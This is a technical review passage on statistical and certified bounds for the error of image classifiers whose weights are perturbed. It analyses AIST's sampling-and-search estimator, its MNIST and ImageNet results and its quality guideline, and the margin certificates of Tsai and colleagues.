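The formula for Ā needs no union bound because it concerns one number for the whole test set instead of one for each example. AIST takes this formula from Langford and Caruana's *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, which bounds the error of networks with random noise on their parameters. The formula with √n comes from PAC-Bayes theory. Isobe's earlier talk on noise-perturbed classifiers, *ノイズ付加汎化誤差上界による機械学習モデルの確率的保証付き評価* (磯部, 2023), applied PAC-Bayes theorems to the test error instead of the training error. The usual PAC-Bayes penalty is zero here because the test examples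 influenced neither the weights nor the box.

With AIST's settings and m = 1,215, an observed error rate of 1% gives a bound of 2.9%. This is looser than necessary, because the √n term lets a PAC-Bayes bound cover many distributions at once and here there is only one. Hoeffding proved the inverse-kl bound without √n for averages of any independent numbers between 0 and 1, and his version lowers the bound to 2.6%.

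Pairing each test example with its own fresh perturbation does better still. It produces 5,000 independent results, so an observed error rate of 1% gives a limit of 1.3% at the same confidence. This takes 5,000 classifications, while AIST's formula needs about six million. The pairs are therefore the better choice for a tester who only wants the average perturbed error. The six million classifications are useful for the generalisation risk, which depends on each example's individual error and can't be estimated from a single draw per example.

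### A threshold that turns the test into a count

Isobe's choice of θ makes the calculation for each example unnecessary. If no draw harms an example, then r̂ = 0, and the inverse-kl bound reduces to the earlier limit for a run of harmless draws, with δ₀/2n in place of δ:

r̄ = 1 − (δ₀/2n)^(1/m).

The fixed threshold θ equals this number. An example passes, with r̄ = θ, if none of its m draws fails. Even one failure raises r̄ above θ, and the example counts as risky. The observed share of risky examples is therefore q̄ = n₁/n, where n₁ is the number of examples with at least one failing draw. The threshold depends only on m, n and δ₀, which the tester knows before making any draws.

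Usually the tester will choose θ and wants to know how many draws it takes. Solving the formula for m gives

m ≥ ln(δ₀/2n) / ln(1 − θ).

With AIST's n = 5,000, δ₀ = 0.05 and θ = 1%, this is ln 0.000005 / ln 0.99 = 1,214.5, which rounds up to the 1,215 draws in its test. The 2 in the formula allows for errors in both directions. Only an underestimate would do harm here, so the 2 could be dropped and 1,146 draws would be enough.

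An example can count as risky even when its true individual error is well below θ = 1%. One error in 1,215 draws is an observed rate of less than 0.1%, but it raises the limit r̄ to 1.3%. An example with a true individual error of 0.1% has a 70% chance of at least one failing draw, which is enough to count it as risky. The test is therefore conservative and can overstate G(1%) considerably. A tester who wanted a closer estimate could make more draws and compare each r̄ with θ instead of counting every failure.

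The threshold largely determines the cost of the test:

| Tolerance threshold θ | Draws needed | Classifications for 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 | 0.6 million |
| 1% | 1,215 | 6.1 million |
| 0.1% | 12,200 | 61 million |
| 0.01% | 122,055 | 610 million |

The test set size and the confidence level have much less effect on the number of draws. At θ = 1%, doubling the test set to 10,000 examples adds only 69 draws, and lowering δ₀ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 389.

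### Searching the examples that look safe

Isobe adds the gradient-based search to catch inputs that the classifier gets wrong only under a well-chosen perturbation. An example counts as risky if the search finds an adversarial perturbation for it, even if none of the random draws caused an error. The threshold is therefore adaptive, set to zero for examples with a known adversarial perturbation and to θ for the others.

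AIST's search also moves only between the corners of the box, where every weight is at its limit, while a uniform random draw almost always lands in the interior. If an example has a harmful region that reaches none of the corners, the search cannot find it, but the random draws will if the region is large enough.

In the 2024 technical report, the random draws come first and the search then goes through the examples that survived them. Version 2 of the program reverses the order. Its three tools for testing a finished classifier are called search, measure and estimate, and measure needs the output file of search. Isobe (磯部, 2025), in *敵対的摂動に対するニューラル分類器の確率的安全性保証*, a poster on version 2, gives a formula for the number of draws that fits this order. A test for one perturbation ratio then goes as follows:

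1. Choose the perturbation ratio α, the tolerance threshold θ, the total failure probability δ and the part δ₀ for the random draws. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Run the gradient-based search on every example. Mark the example as risky if the search finds an adversarial perturbation. This includes every example that the unperturbed network gets wrong, because u = 0 lies in the box.
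3. Count the examples for which the search found nothing. Call this number n₀.
4. Compute the number of draws, m = ln(δ₀/2n₀)/ln(1 − θ), and round it up.
5. Draw m new perturbations from the box and classify the n₀ remaining examples with each perturbed network. Mark an example as risky if any of them gets it wrong.
6. Divide the number of risky examples by n to get q̄.
7. Report kl⁻¹(q̄, ln(2/(δ − δ₀))/n) as the upper bound on the generalisation risk, together with α, θ and the confidence 1 − δ.

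The poster gives an example with θ = 2%, a failure probability of 0.1 and 800 examples on which the search found nothing. The formula gives 479.2, so 480 draws are enough. If the 0.1 is meant to cover the whole 90% guarantee, part of it must also cover the step to unseen inputs. If half is left for the draws, the required number of draws, m, rises to 514.

Searching first hardly reduces the number of draws the formula gives. For a test set of 1,000, it would give 491 draws without the search and 480 with it. The search saves more draws by marking some examples as risky, because those examples need no random draws unless the tester also wants AIST's bound on the average perturbed error.

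The final bound covers inputs on which the search would succeed as well as inputs with an individual error above θ, so it depends on the quality of the search. A better search finds more adversarial perturbations and raises the bound, while a search with a badly chosen step size may find none and produce a lower bound. The lower number is still a correct bound on G(θ), because the random draws alone justify it. But a buyer can fairly compare two classifiers by their risk bounds only if the same search, with the same number of steps, produced both.

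AIST summarises the adaptive threshold by its mean over all inputs, Θ. To get an upper limit on Θ, it computes an inverse-kl limit on the share of inputs that look safe, then multiplies this share by the threshold for that many examples. If 4,000 of 5,000 examples look safe after 1,215 draws, the limit on Θ is about 0.80%. Θ can be low even when the classifier is unsafe, because every example found to be risky contributes a threshold of zero, so Θ approaches zero as the search succeeds on more inputs. Θ is therefore useful only alongside the risk bound. Like the risk bound, the limit on Θ can fail with probability δ, so by the union bound both hold together with confidence 1 − 2δ, which is 80% in AIST's settings.

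### When to count the examples that look safe

The order of the search and the draws also matters for the proof, because the tester has to fix the list of statements covered by the union bound before making the draws. The fixed threshold meets this condition because its list contains all n test examples. For the adaptive threshold, however, the 2024 technical report replaces n with n₀₀, the number of examples that have survived both the draws and the search. The tester knows this number only afterwards. AIST does not discuss this problem, and the argument below is an independent check of its formula.

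Suppose all 5,000 test examples have an individual error of 0.57%, and the search finds nothing. Each example has a 0.1% chance of surviving 1,215 draws, so about five will survive. For five examples, AIST's formula gives 95% confidence that none has an individual error above a threshold of 0.44%, but all five have an error of 0.57%. If the failures of different examples are independent, at least one example survives in 99% of such tests, and in nearly all of those the threshold is too low.

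The formula is wrong because it treats the five surviving examples as if the tester had picked them in advance, and ignores the 4,995 that failed. Five examples picked in advance would very probably all have failed, but a few out of 5,000 are likely to survive by luck.

The error is small and easy to correct. Putting the full n back into the formula gives a threshold of 1.0%, which is correct for the five remaining examples. The number of risky examples and the risk bound computed from it stay the same, and only their θ rises. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the count, the correct threshold is at most 3.3 times the stated one with AIST's settings, and usually much closer to it. For instance, if half of the 5,000 examples look safe, the stated threshold is 0.94% instead of 1.0%.

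The formula on Isobe's poster avoids the problem because it computes m from n₀, so the tester must know n₀ before making any draws. By then the search has fixed the list, and the new draws are independent of it. The search must still not use the random test's draws, for instance as starting points. The tester must also choose θ before looking at the test data, because the step to unseen inputs treats "riskier than θ" as a fixed property of each input. A tester who instead fixes m and works out θ afterwards should use n in the formula, not n₀.

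### What the tolerance threshold leaves open

An input that passes may still have adversarial perturbations in up to a fraction θ of the box's volume, so the bound does not cap the worst-case perturbed error W. For example, 0.5% of the box could be harmful for every input, and the gradient search could miss all of it. If the random draws also happen to miss it for every test example, the risk bound is 0.07% while W is 100%. The true risk G(1%) of such a classifier is zero whatever the draws. The bound does not cap S, the error of the single worst perturbed network, either. If the same 0.5% is harmful for all inputs, a single perturbation from it makes the network wrong on every input.

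According to AIST, a strict definition of the worst case would set θ to zero, because one would have to check whether even a single adversarial perturbation exists. AIST accepts a larger value because a threshold of zero is often too strict for practical classifiers and that check is often computationally unrealistic.

The argument that random tests alone take too much computation is sound. Isobe's poster estimates that finding adversarial perturbations this way might take ten billion random draws or more. It also reports that one setting for Xception, an image classifier, took about 100 minutes on 16 processor cores with a threshold of at most 2%. If the draws account for most of that time, a threshold of 0.02% would take about a week.

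Whether a threshold of zero is too strict depends on what changes the weights. A threshold of 1% is reasonable against random noise, because the inputs that pass add at most one percentage point in total to the average perturbed error. It is hard to justify against an attacker, who doesn't draw perturbations at random and gains just as much from a rare one. The poster still recommends the generalisation risk for judging resistance to deliberate attacks, but this is reasonable only to the extent that the search imitates the attacker well.

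Lowering θ would not help much against an attacker, even if the extra draws took little computing time. In the linear model with 121,930 equally influential weights, an input with an individual error of 1% has a margin of 2.3 standard deviations. The worst perturbation shifts the output by 605 standard deviations, about 260 times what the attacker needs. An input with an individual error of one in a billion has a margin of 6.0 standard deviations, so the same perturbation is still about 100 times what the attacker needs. Reaching the one-in-a-billion threshold for 5,000 examples would take about 12 billion draws.

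The search results give a lower limit on the worst-case perturbed error. In the earlier example, 300 successes on 5,000 test inputs gave a limit of 6% for the test set. Applying the inverse-kl reasoning in the other direction extends the limit to all inputs, so W is at least 5.2% with 95% confidence. This limit requires no tolerance threshold, and a better search can only raise it.

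## What the AIST estimator found on MNIST and ImageNet classifiers

Isobe ran the estimator on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and large networks that classify objects in photographs (ImageNet). On MNIST, the gradient search found harmful perturbations in much smaller boxes than random sampling did, but its advantage was much smaller than the linear model predicts.

### Eight networks for handwritten digits

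For the first experiment, AIST used different settings to train eight convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of digits. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at many positions in the image. Each test used 5,000 held-out images and 1,215 random perturbations, which corresponds to a tolerance threshold of 1%. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

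The perturbations changed 121,930 weights and biases but not the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation, so the bounds don't cover changes to those parameters. This could matter because the normalisation layers were the most vulnerable part of ResNet-34 in the test by Sun and colleagues.

For network 4, AIST gives the perturbation ratio at which each bound starts to rise:

| Upper bound on | Starts to rise at α |
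|---|---|
| Generalisation risk, random draws and search | 0.01 |
| Generalisation risk, random draws only | 0.1 |
| Average perturbed error | 1 |

At α = 1, a random draw can put each weight anywhere between zero and twice its trained value, and the average perturbed error has only begun to grow. The search finds weight changes as small as 1% that cause additional errors. Someone who saw only the average error would think that the network tolerates changes a hundred times as large.

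AIST also reports that the bounds lie about 1 to 2 percentage points above the measured rates in all eight networks, at α = 0.3 for the average error and α = 0.003 for the risk, and concludes that the bounds are tight. For the risk, however, the formula guarantees a small gap for any network. With 5,000 images and a failure probability of 0.05 for the step to unseen inputs, the inverse-kl bound can exceed the observed share of risky images by at most 1.9 points. The small gap therefore confirms that 5,000 images are enough to extend the observed share to new images. It is not evidence that the observed share is close to the worst-case perturbed error, which also depends on how many adversarial perturbations the search missed.

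Networks with almost the same ordinary test error often had clearly different errors once AIST perturbed their weights. Random and searched perturbations did not always rank the networks in the same order. Under random perturbations, the error of network 3 rose clearly faster than that of network 4, but under searched perturbations the two networks differed little.

One possible explanation is that Network 3 depends more heavily on a small number of weights. In the linear model, random draws do more damage when a few weights dominate. Suppose one network has 100 equally influential weights, another has 1,000, and the worst loss of margin is the same for both. The search would do equal damage to both, but random draws would change the margin about three times as much in the network with 100.

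### Why the search gained only a factor of ten

With 121,930 equally influential weights, the linear model predicts that random draws need a box about 160 times as wide as the search does. In network 4, the factor was about 10. AIST gives the starting points only as powers of ten, so the true factor could be 5 or 20, but rounding can't explain the whole gap between 10 and 160.

The linear model does better on the other tenfold step in the table, from the sampled risk to the average error. If the images' margins are spread evenly near zero, the share of images that fail in at least one of 1,215 draws is proportional to the largest loss of margin among the draws, which averages at most 3.8 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, the rise in the average error is proportional to the mean loss, counting gains as zero, which is 0.4 standard deviations. This ignores images that the network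 gets wrong and a perturbation corrects. The average error should therefore need a box up to about nine times as wide to rise as much as the sampled risk. The agreement may be partly luck, because a network is unlikely to respond linearly when its weights can double.

The search's advantage may fall short because the network is more sensitive to some weights than to others. The linear model would give a factor of 10 for about 470 equally influential weights, so network 4 behaves as if only that many of its 121,930 weights mattered. This is plausible for a convolutional network, because a weight in the first layer acts at hundreds of positions in a 28 by 28 image, while a weight in a final, fully connected layer acts only once. Many neurons also output zero for any given image, so the weights that carry their output to the next layer have no influence.

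Curvature could contribute too, since it can keep the effects of random changes from cancelling. The random draws began to cause errors only at α = 0.1, where the linear approximation is less reliable than at 0.01. A tester could check for this by recording the margins as well as the errors in the 1,215 draws. In the linear model the average change in margin is zero, so a clear drop in the average margin would point to curvature.

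The search shows that harmful perturbations exist at α = 0.01, but a better search might find them in a smaller box, which would move the factor closer to 160. Tsai and colleagues' method can rule out harmful perturbations, but AIST made a comparison with it only on three smaller networks.

Uneven sensitivity seems the most likely main cause, because it doesn't require the search to have failed and would also explain why networks 3 and 4 differ. AIST's results don't settle the question, however. The cause matters to anyone worried about tampering, because if the search was incomplete, the network is more fragile than the risk bound suggests. Under the other two explanations, the bound's description of the worst case still holds.

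### The effect of regularisation

The estimator's web page also compares two classifiers that differ only in L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. AIST trained one classifier without it and one with a coefficient of 0.001. Their errors were the same when the weights were unperturbed, but the regularised classifier was more robust to perturbation. As with network 4, the risk bound with search began to rise at a perturbation ratio about a hundredth of the one at which the average error began to rise.

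Smaller weights alone cannot explain the improvement, because halving every weight also halves every change the relative box allows. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, halving all the weights and adjusting the biases to match does not change how the network ranks the classes under any relative perturbation.

Regularisation must therefore have changed the pattern of the weights. If a linear classifier's margin of 2 comes from positive contributions of 51 and negative ones of 49, moving every weight by 2% in the harmful direction removes the margin. If the same margin comes from contributions of 3 and 1, every weight has to move by 50%. L2 regularisation penalises large weights that mostly offset each other, which may be why the regularised classifier was more robust.

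### Six networks for photographs

The second experiment used networks of a more practical size. Isobe (磯部) tested six well-known image classifiers with tens to hundreds of layers: NASNet-Mobile, NASNet-Large, Inception-v3, Xception, VGG-19 and DenseNet-201. The test set was 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Isobe ran the gradient search first, then made random draws with a tolerance threshold of 2%.

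Isobe reports a measured risk of 31.8% for NASNet-Large at α = 0.0003, where each weight can move by at most 0.03%. This means that 318 of the 1,000 images counted as risky. The upper bound on the generalisation risk was 35.7%, with at least 90% confidence. Both figures include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

The bound depends on how the tester divides the total failure probability of 0.1 between the draws and the step to unseen images, and Isobe doesn't give the division. The formula from the technical report narrows it down:

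| Failure probability left for the step to unseen images | Bound for 318 risky images in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.9% |
| 0.067 | 35.7% |
| 0.1 | 35.5% |

Splitting the 0.1 evenly, as in the MNIST test, would give a bound of 35.9%. The reported figure fits if about a third of the 0.1 was assigned to the draws and two thirds to generalizing to unseen images. The split makes little practical difference. A larger test set would help more, since the same measured risk on 5,000 images would lower the bound to about 33.5%.

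Isobe states the result with a tolerance threshold of "at most 1.4%", although the random test allows 2%. The lower number is evidently the mean threshold Θ, which counts every risky image as zero. Removing the risky images leaves 682 of 1,000, so the inverse-kl limit on the share that looks safe is 71.7%, and 71.7% of 2% is 1.4%. A reader could easily mistake 1.4% for the limit for each image that passed, which is 2%.

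With the split that reproduces 35.7%, the 682 remaining images of NASNet-Large would need only 526 draws, slightly more than the 480 in the poster's example.

Isobe estimates that ten billion draws would be needed without a search, which is far too many to run. If about 500 draws took most of the 100 minutes for one Xception setting, ten billion would take nearly 4,000 years. Even hardware a thousand times as fast would need about four years for one network at one perturbation ratio.

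Isobe singles out VGG-19 because its results suggest that many images have very small regions of harmful perturbations, which barely raise the average error. These results are a good reason to report both bounds.

The gap between searched and random perturbations may be wider in these networks than on MNIST. Isobe gives a breakdown of the risk at α = 0.0003 and of the average error at α = 0.3. These ratios differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with 100 for MNIST. The linear model also predicts a wider gap for networks with more weights. But Isobe chose these ratios to illustrate the results, and they may not be where the bounds start to rise.

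### Stability in a quality guideline

AIST developed the estimator to support a broader scheme for assessing machine learning products. The third edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) asks developers to assess, among other things, the "stability of trained models", meaning that a model responds as expected to inputs outside its data sets. The guideline is voluntary. It sets three levels of evidence for stability:

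- At level 1, developers record what they did to prevent overfitting, for example regularisation.
- At level 2, they also record how the model performs on data with small amounts of added noise.
- At level 3, they provide a formal guarantee for data outside the data sets.

The required level rises with the safety demands on the product. The guideline requires level 3 from safety level 1 upward, and its committee has deferred any further requirements for safety levels 2 to 4.

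The estimator produces a guarantee for unseen inputs, as level 3 requires, although the guarantee is statistical. But the guideline addresses noise in the inputs, such as a dirty camera lens or a sticker on a road sign, while the estimator changes the weights. AIST argues that weights can be perturbed whatever the type of input, and that perturbing them reveals differences between classifiers that do not show up in ordinary test errors. It also cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that robustness to weight changes correlates strongly with performance on unseen data.

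The correlation is a weak reason to use the estimator, because the tester already has 5,000 held-out images and can use them to bound the ordinary error on unseen data directly. The correlation would be more useful to someone who had only training data.

The connection is more direct in networks whose first layer is fully connected. Raising one input value by 1% has the same effect as raising all the weights attached to it by 1%. A proof that no perturbation in the relative box causes an error would therefore also cover all input changes of the same relative size, but the estimator gives no such proof. Perturbations that change all the weights of an input by the same percentage make up a vanishing share of the box, so random draws practically never include one. The connection is weaker in convolutional networks because they apply the same weights at every position, so changing the weights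 can imitate a brighter image but not noise in individual pixels.

### Reading the bounds in a specification

AIST suggests that suppliers who pass on a trained classifier include curves of both bounds in its performance specification. This would fit the purposes AIST lists in the fourth edition of the guideline: customers can write quality requirements into a development contract, suppliers can declare that a product meets them, and an independent body may one day certify it.

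A buyer of NASNet-Large could learn from such a specification that, with 90% confidence, at most 35.7% of new images are risky if no weight changes by more than 0.03%. The bound holds only for images from the same distribution as the test images, although Isobe describes it as valid for "any data set". The buyer would also need the ordinary error rate to see how much of the risk comes from weight changes.

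The perturbation ratio must match the buyer's hardware. Rounding to the 16-bit half-precision format changes most weights by up to 0.05%, which exceeds the 0.03% in the example. Rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit values, with 127 steps between zero and the largest weight, can change any weight smaller than about 39% of the largest by more than 1%, and the smallest weights become zero. A specification for α = 0.01 would not cover this. A buyer who knows the exact rounding doesn't need the bound and can test the rounded network instead.

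The confidence level applies to a single point on the curve. If a supplier reports bounds for ten perturbation ratios at 90% confidence each, the union bound gives no useful confidence that all ten hold. Allowing each a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would give 90% confidence in all ten together. In the MNIST test, with an even split, this would take 1,444 draws per ratio instead of 1,215, and the bound for an observed risk of 2% would rise from 2.6% to 2.8%. A buyer who picks the best of several classifiers by their bounds needs the same correction.

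Adoption is hard to judge. The web page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists the Japanese fourth edition of December 2023 as the latest and its English translation as forthcoming. The same committee has since written a separate guideline for generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025). The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute devotes an appendix to the fourth edition, so the guideline itself remains in circulation.

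All the results above come from AIST, and no one else appears to have replicated them or published criticism of the estimator. Another group could repeat the tests, since the program is free and works with trained classifiers. A stronger search on network 4 would be especially useful because it would show how much of the shortfall from 160 to 10 is due to perturbations that AIST's search missed.

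## Margin certificates: bounding every perturbation without sampling

A margin certificate proves that no perturbation in the allowed set changes a given prediction. Random sampling can't prove this because it always leaves a tolerance threshold, and a gradient-based search can't because it may miss a perturbation that changes the prediction. The usual method is to calculate an upper limit on how much any allowed perturbation could reduce the margin. If the input's margin is larger than this limit, the prediction is safe. If it is smaller, the prediction may still be safe, since the limit is usually higher than the true worst-case reduction.

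### How an error passes through the layers

Tsai and colleagues derive such a limit for feed-forward networks without biases. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must never be negative, never fall as its input rises, and never change by more than its input does. ReLU meets all three conditions. The last layer has no activation function and outputs the class scores. Each weight in layer k may increase or decrease by up to εₖ.

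Suppose first that only the weights of one layer change, by at most ε each, and that this is not the last layer. The argument follows the error forward:

1. A neuron in the changed layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. This sum can move by at most ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs.
2. The activation function cannot enlarge the error.
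3. A neuron in the next layer receives these errors through its own weights. At worst they all push in the same direction, so its error is at most the incoming error times the sum of its absolute weights. Let r be the largest such sum in the layer.
4. Each further layer multiplies the error by its own r.
5. In the last layer, only the difference between two class scores matters. Let c be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of the two classes.

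With L layers and a change in layer N, this gives

loss of margin ≤ ε · ‖z‖₁ · r_(N+1) · … · r_(L−1) · c.

If only the last layer changes, the margin can fall by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, because the weights of the correct class and those of its rival can move in opposite directions. The tester has to compare this limit with the margin over every rival class.

The product of these factors grows quickly. In a made-up network with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the sizes that Tsai and colleagues use, and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the second layer multiplies an error by about 12.8 and the third by 6.4. If the pixel values of an image add up to 100 and c is 4.8, a change of ε in the first layer alone could reduce the margin by up to about 39,000ε. An image with a margin of 10 would be certified as safe only for ε below 0.00025, which is 0.25% of the average absolute weight.

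The limit is exact in special cases. Tsai and colleagues give one in which the last layer has only positive weights, every weight for one class is larger than every weight for the other, and all neurons in the previous layer have the same sum of absolute weights. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so part of the error cancels. In the made-up network, 2,048 paths lead from each first-layer neuron to each class score. If the signs of the weights were random, the true worst loss from the first layer would be roughly 50 times smaller than the limit.

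### A network small enough to check by hand

When all layers change, the limits for the separate layers add up. But changes in the early layers can enlarge the inputs of the later ones, so the all-layer theorem replaces ‖z‖₁ in each later layer with the largest value it could reach.

A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes shows how tight the bound can be. Both inputs are 1. The first hidden neuron has weights 2 and 1, so it outputs 3. The second has weights 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. The correct class's score is the first neuron's output and the rival class's score is the second's, so the margin is 2. Each weight, including the zeros, may change by up to 0.1.

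- First layer: each hidden neuron can shift by 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. The final weights of the two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so c = 2 and the loss is at most 0.4.
- Last layer: the hidden outputs can reach 3.2 and 1.2, which add up to 4.4, so the loss is at most 2 × 0.1 × 4.4 = 0.88.

The theorem therefore limits the total loss to 1.28 and guarantees a margin of at least 0.72.

The true worst perturbation lowers the first hidden neuron to 2.8 and raises the second to 1.2. It also moves every final weight against the correct class, whose score falls to 2.40 while the rival's rises to 1.60. This leaves a margin of 0.80, so the true worst loss is 1.20. The theorem overstates this loss slightly because it counts the first neuron at 2.8 in one term and at 3.2 in the other. For a general ε, the true worst loss is 12ε and the theorem gives 12ε + 8ε². The certificate holds up to ε = 0.151, and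 the first error appears at ε = 0.167.

Inactive neurons loosen the limit much more. A hidden neuron with weights −3 and −2 has a weighted sum of −5, which a perturbation can raise only to −4.8, so its output stays at zero. But if its final weights are 1 for the correct class and −1 for the rival, adding it raises c by 2 and the limit by 0.4. Adding two such neurons brings the limit to 2.08, which exceeds the margin, so the theorem no longer certifies the input even though the classifier's behaviour has not changed.

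Applying the theorem to a different perturbation set also loosens the bound. If each weight of the original network may change by up to 10% of its own size, as in AIST's relative box, the true worst margin is 1.22. The theorem as it stands requires enclosing this set in a box with one width per layer, 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the last, and then guarantees a margin of only 0.24. Repeating the derivation with α|w| in place of ε would close most of this gap.

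### A gap in the proof for deeper networks

The all-layer theorem is sound for two layers, but a hand check shows it can fail for three. To find the largest possible inputs of each layer, Tsai and colleagues raise every weight after the first layer by its full allowance. This is wrong when a later weight is negative, because lowering the output of the neuron that feeds it then gives a larger input.

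In a small example network, the input is 1, two first-layer neurons have a weight of 1 each, one second-layer neuron has weights 1 and −1, and the final weights are 1 for both classes. Each weight may change by up to 0.1. Under the theorem's recipe, the second-layer neuron's largest output is 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.22. Lowering the weight of the second neuron in the first layer to 0.9 raises that output to 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40. The last layer can therefore change the difference between the two class scores by 0.08, but the theorem's bound is only 0.044.

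This can produce a false certificate. A network with 100 copies of the second-layer neuron, and one more neuron that favours the correct class, can have a margin of 8.5. The theorem bounds the loss of margin at 8.23, but an allowed perturbation reduces the margin by 9.03. (This calculation uses the sums r defined above, as the proof does. The formula in the paper's main text has a separate error, since it adds up the weights leaving each neuron instead of those entering it.) The theorem can be repaired by computing the range of every neuron properly, as interval propagation does.

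### From certified test examples to unseen inputs

A sound certificate turns a held-out test set into a bound on the worst-case perturbed error W with no tolerance threshold. Whether the method certifies an example depends only on the example, the trained weights and the perturbation set, all of which are fixed before the test. The tester counts the examples that it fails to certify, including those that the unperturbed network already gets wrong. If there are k of them among n, then

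W ≤ kl⁻¹(k/n, ln(1/δ)/n) with confidence 1 − δ.

The test uses no random perturbations, so the whole failure probability δ can be allotted to generalizing from the tested examples to unseen inputs. Applying the all-layer theorem takes about two passes through the network per example, or 10,000 for 5,000 examples, compared with six million for AIST's random test.

If the certificate fails on 1,000 of 5,000 examples, W is at most 21.4% with 95% confidence. If a search succeeds on 300 of the same examples, as in the earlier case, W is at least 5.2%, and both limits hold together with 90% confidence. A better certificate or a better search could narrow this range by resolving some of the 700 examples that are neither certified nor broken.

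AIST compared a certificate with its estimator on three small three-layer MNIST networks, trained with L2 coefficients of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the certificate, it used the all-layer theorem of Tsai and colleagues to put an upper bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation. AIST describes this bound as having a threshold of 0% and a confidence of 100%, while the estimator's result had a mean threshold below 1% and a confidence of at least 95%.

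The certificate gave larger error bounds, as expected from a stricter guarantee. Both methods showed similar tendencies in the networks' robustness. But AIST used different perturbation scales for the two sets of curves, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from looseness in the certificate and how much from perturbations that the estimator's search missed.

The 100% confidence level applies only to the test images, and extending the result to new images brings the confidence below 100%. The 100% also depends on how AIST counts layers. If "three-layer" means three layers of weights, the gap in the proof affects these networks. If the inputs count as a layer, the networks have only two layers of weights and the theorem is sound.

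AIST notes that the method depends strongly on the network's architecture. For example, Tsai and colleagues extend their theorem to convolutional layers by writing each convolution as one large matrix, with a row for every output position. In a 28 by 28 image, a 5 by 5 filter covers 25 pixels, so 759 of the 784 entries in each row must stay zero. But the theorem allows all of these entries to change, which includes many changes that no memory fault could cause. The estimator, by contrast, only requires running the network and computing its gradients.

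### The bound from training data

Tsai and colleagues also bound the worst-case perturbed error without held-out examples. They let the weights of a single layer change and start from a surrogate loss. Let M be an example's margin and Ψ an upper limit on how far an allowed perturbation can reduce it, calculated from the weights and the input as before. The surrogate loss is 1 if M − Ψ ≤ 0, 0 if M − Ψ ≥ γ for some chosen γ, and linear in between. If an allowed perturbation causes an error, then M − Ψ ≤ 0, so the surrogate loss is 1. Its average is therefore never below the corresponding worst-case error rate.

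With confidence 1 − δ, their theorem states

W ≤ Rₙ + (C₁ + C₂)/γ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The left side is the probability that some allowed perturbation of the layer misclassifies a new example. Rₙ is the share of the n training examples for which M is at most Ψ + γ, meaning that M does not exceed the certificate's threshold Ψ by more than γ. C₁ is the usual Rademacher penalty for the network's flexibility. C₂ is an extra penalty for the worst-case term, proportional to ε and to a product of weight sums over all the layers except the perturbed one.

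Both error rates are adversarial because the network will face perturbations in use as well as in the test. The bound behind sharpness-aware minimisation includes perturbations only in the training error, so it limits the error of the unperturbed network. Memory faults change the weights in use, so someone worried about them needs a bound on the perturbed network's error.

Tsai and colleagues call their bounds non-vacuous, but they do not mean that the bounds lie below 100%. They plotted the products of weight norms that dominate two older bounds of this kind. As the training set grew, these products rose for ordinary networks and fell for networks trained with the loss Tsai and colleagues proposed, even without the part that penalises the norms directly. A falling trend is better than a rising one, but it does not show how large the bounds are.

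The level can be estimated from the formula for C₁, which is proportional to the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the most by which a layer can stretch a vector. Shrinking the weights doesn't help, because the same product limits the margins, and γ has to be smaller than the largest margin or every example counts as an error. For four layers and n images with 784 pixels, C₁/γ is at least

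480 · ln n · ln 1568 / √(2n),

if all images have the same Euclidean length. With the 1,000 training images that Tsai and colleagues used, this is about 545. If some images are twice as long as the typical one, it could be half as large. Either way the theorem limits an error rate to tens of thousands of percent, and a limit below 100% would take somewhere between 0.6 and 3 billion images. In the usual sense of the word the bound is vacuous.

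### Training against the worst case

The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. The direct approach would be to search for a harmful perturbation at each step and then train the perturbed network to resist it. Tsai and colleagues argue that this is awkward for weights, because the search and the training both change the same numbers. They replace the search with their formula and minimise

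classification loss + λ · (largest possible loss of margin) + μ · (sum of the layers' weight norms).

The second term comes from the all-layer theorem and the third from the Rademacher bound. The extra terms raised the training time per epoch from 5.1 to 6.7 seconds.

They tested networks with four dense layers on MNIST and attacked them with a gradient-based search. The table gives the accuracy that remained when every weight could move by ε:

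| ε | Ordinary training | Training against searched perturbations | Loss with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 10% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 10% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 12% | 39.6% |

Training directly against searched perturbations failed, doing no better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The combined loss helped at every ε, but the last two results in its column are suspiciously close, given that doubling the width of the box adds a vast number of perturbations. The search may have stalled, and a better one might push the accuracy well below 39%. These figures are upper limits on the worst-case accuracy. The share of images that the theorem certifies would have given a lower limit, but the experiments do not include it.

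The penalty on the norms was meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and larger values of μ did narrow it. Its effect on accuracy under attack is less clear. For networks trained on 1,000 images and attacked at ε = 0.002, accuracy rose from 55.1% without the penalty to 61.3% at μ = 0.004, then fell to 54.4% at μ = 0.006. The comparisons with L1 and L2 penalties repeat the setting without a penalty, and accuracy there was 43.5% and 52.9%. These three results without a penalty should differ only by chance, so the six-point gain could also be chance. Tsai and colleagues give no error bars. At ε = 0.001, the best network with an L2 penalty reached 74.7%, against 75.1% for the best with their penalty, although they say that only theirs helps.

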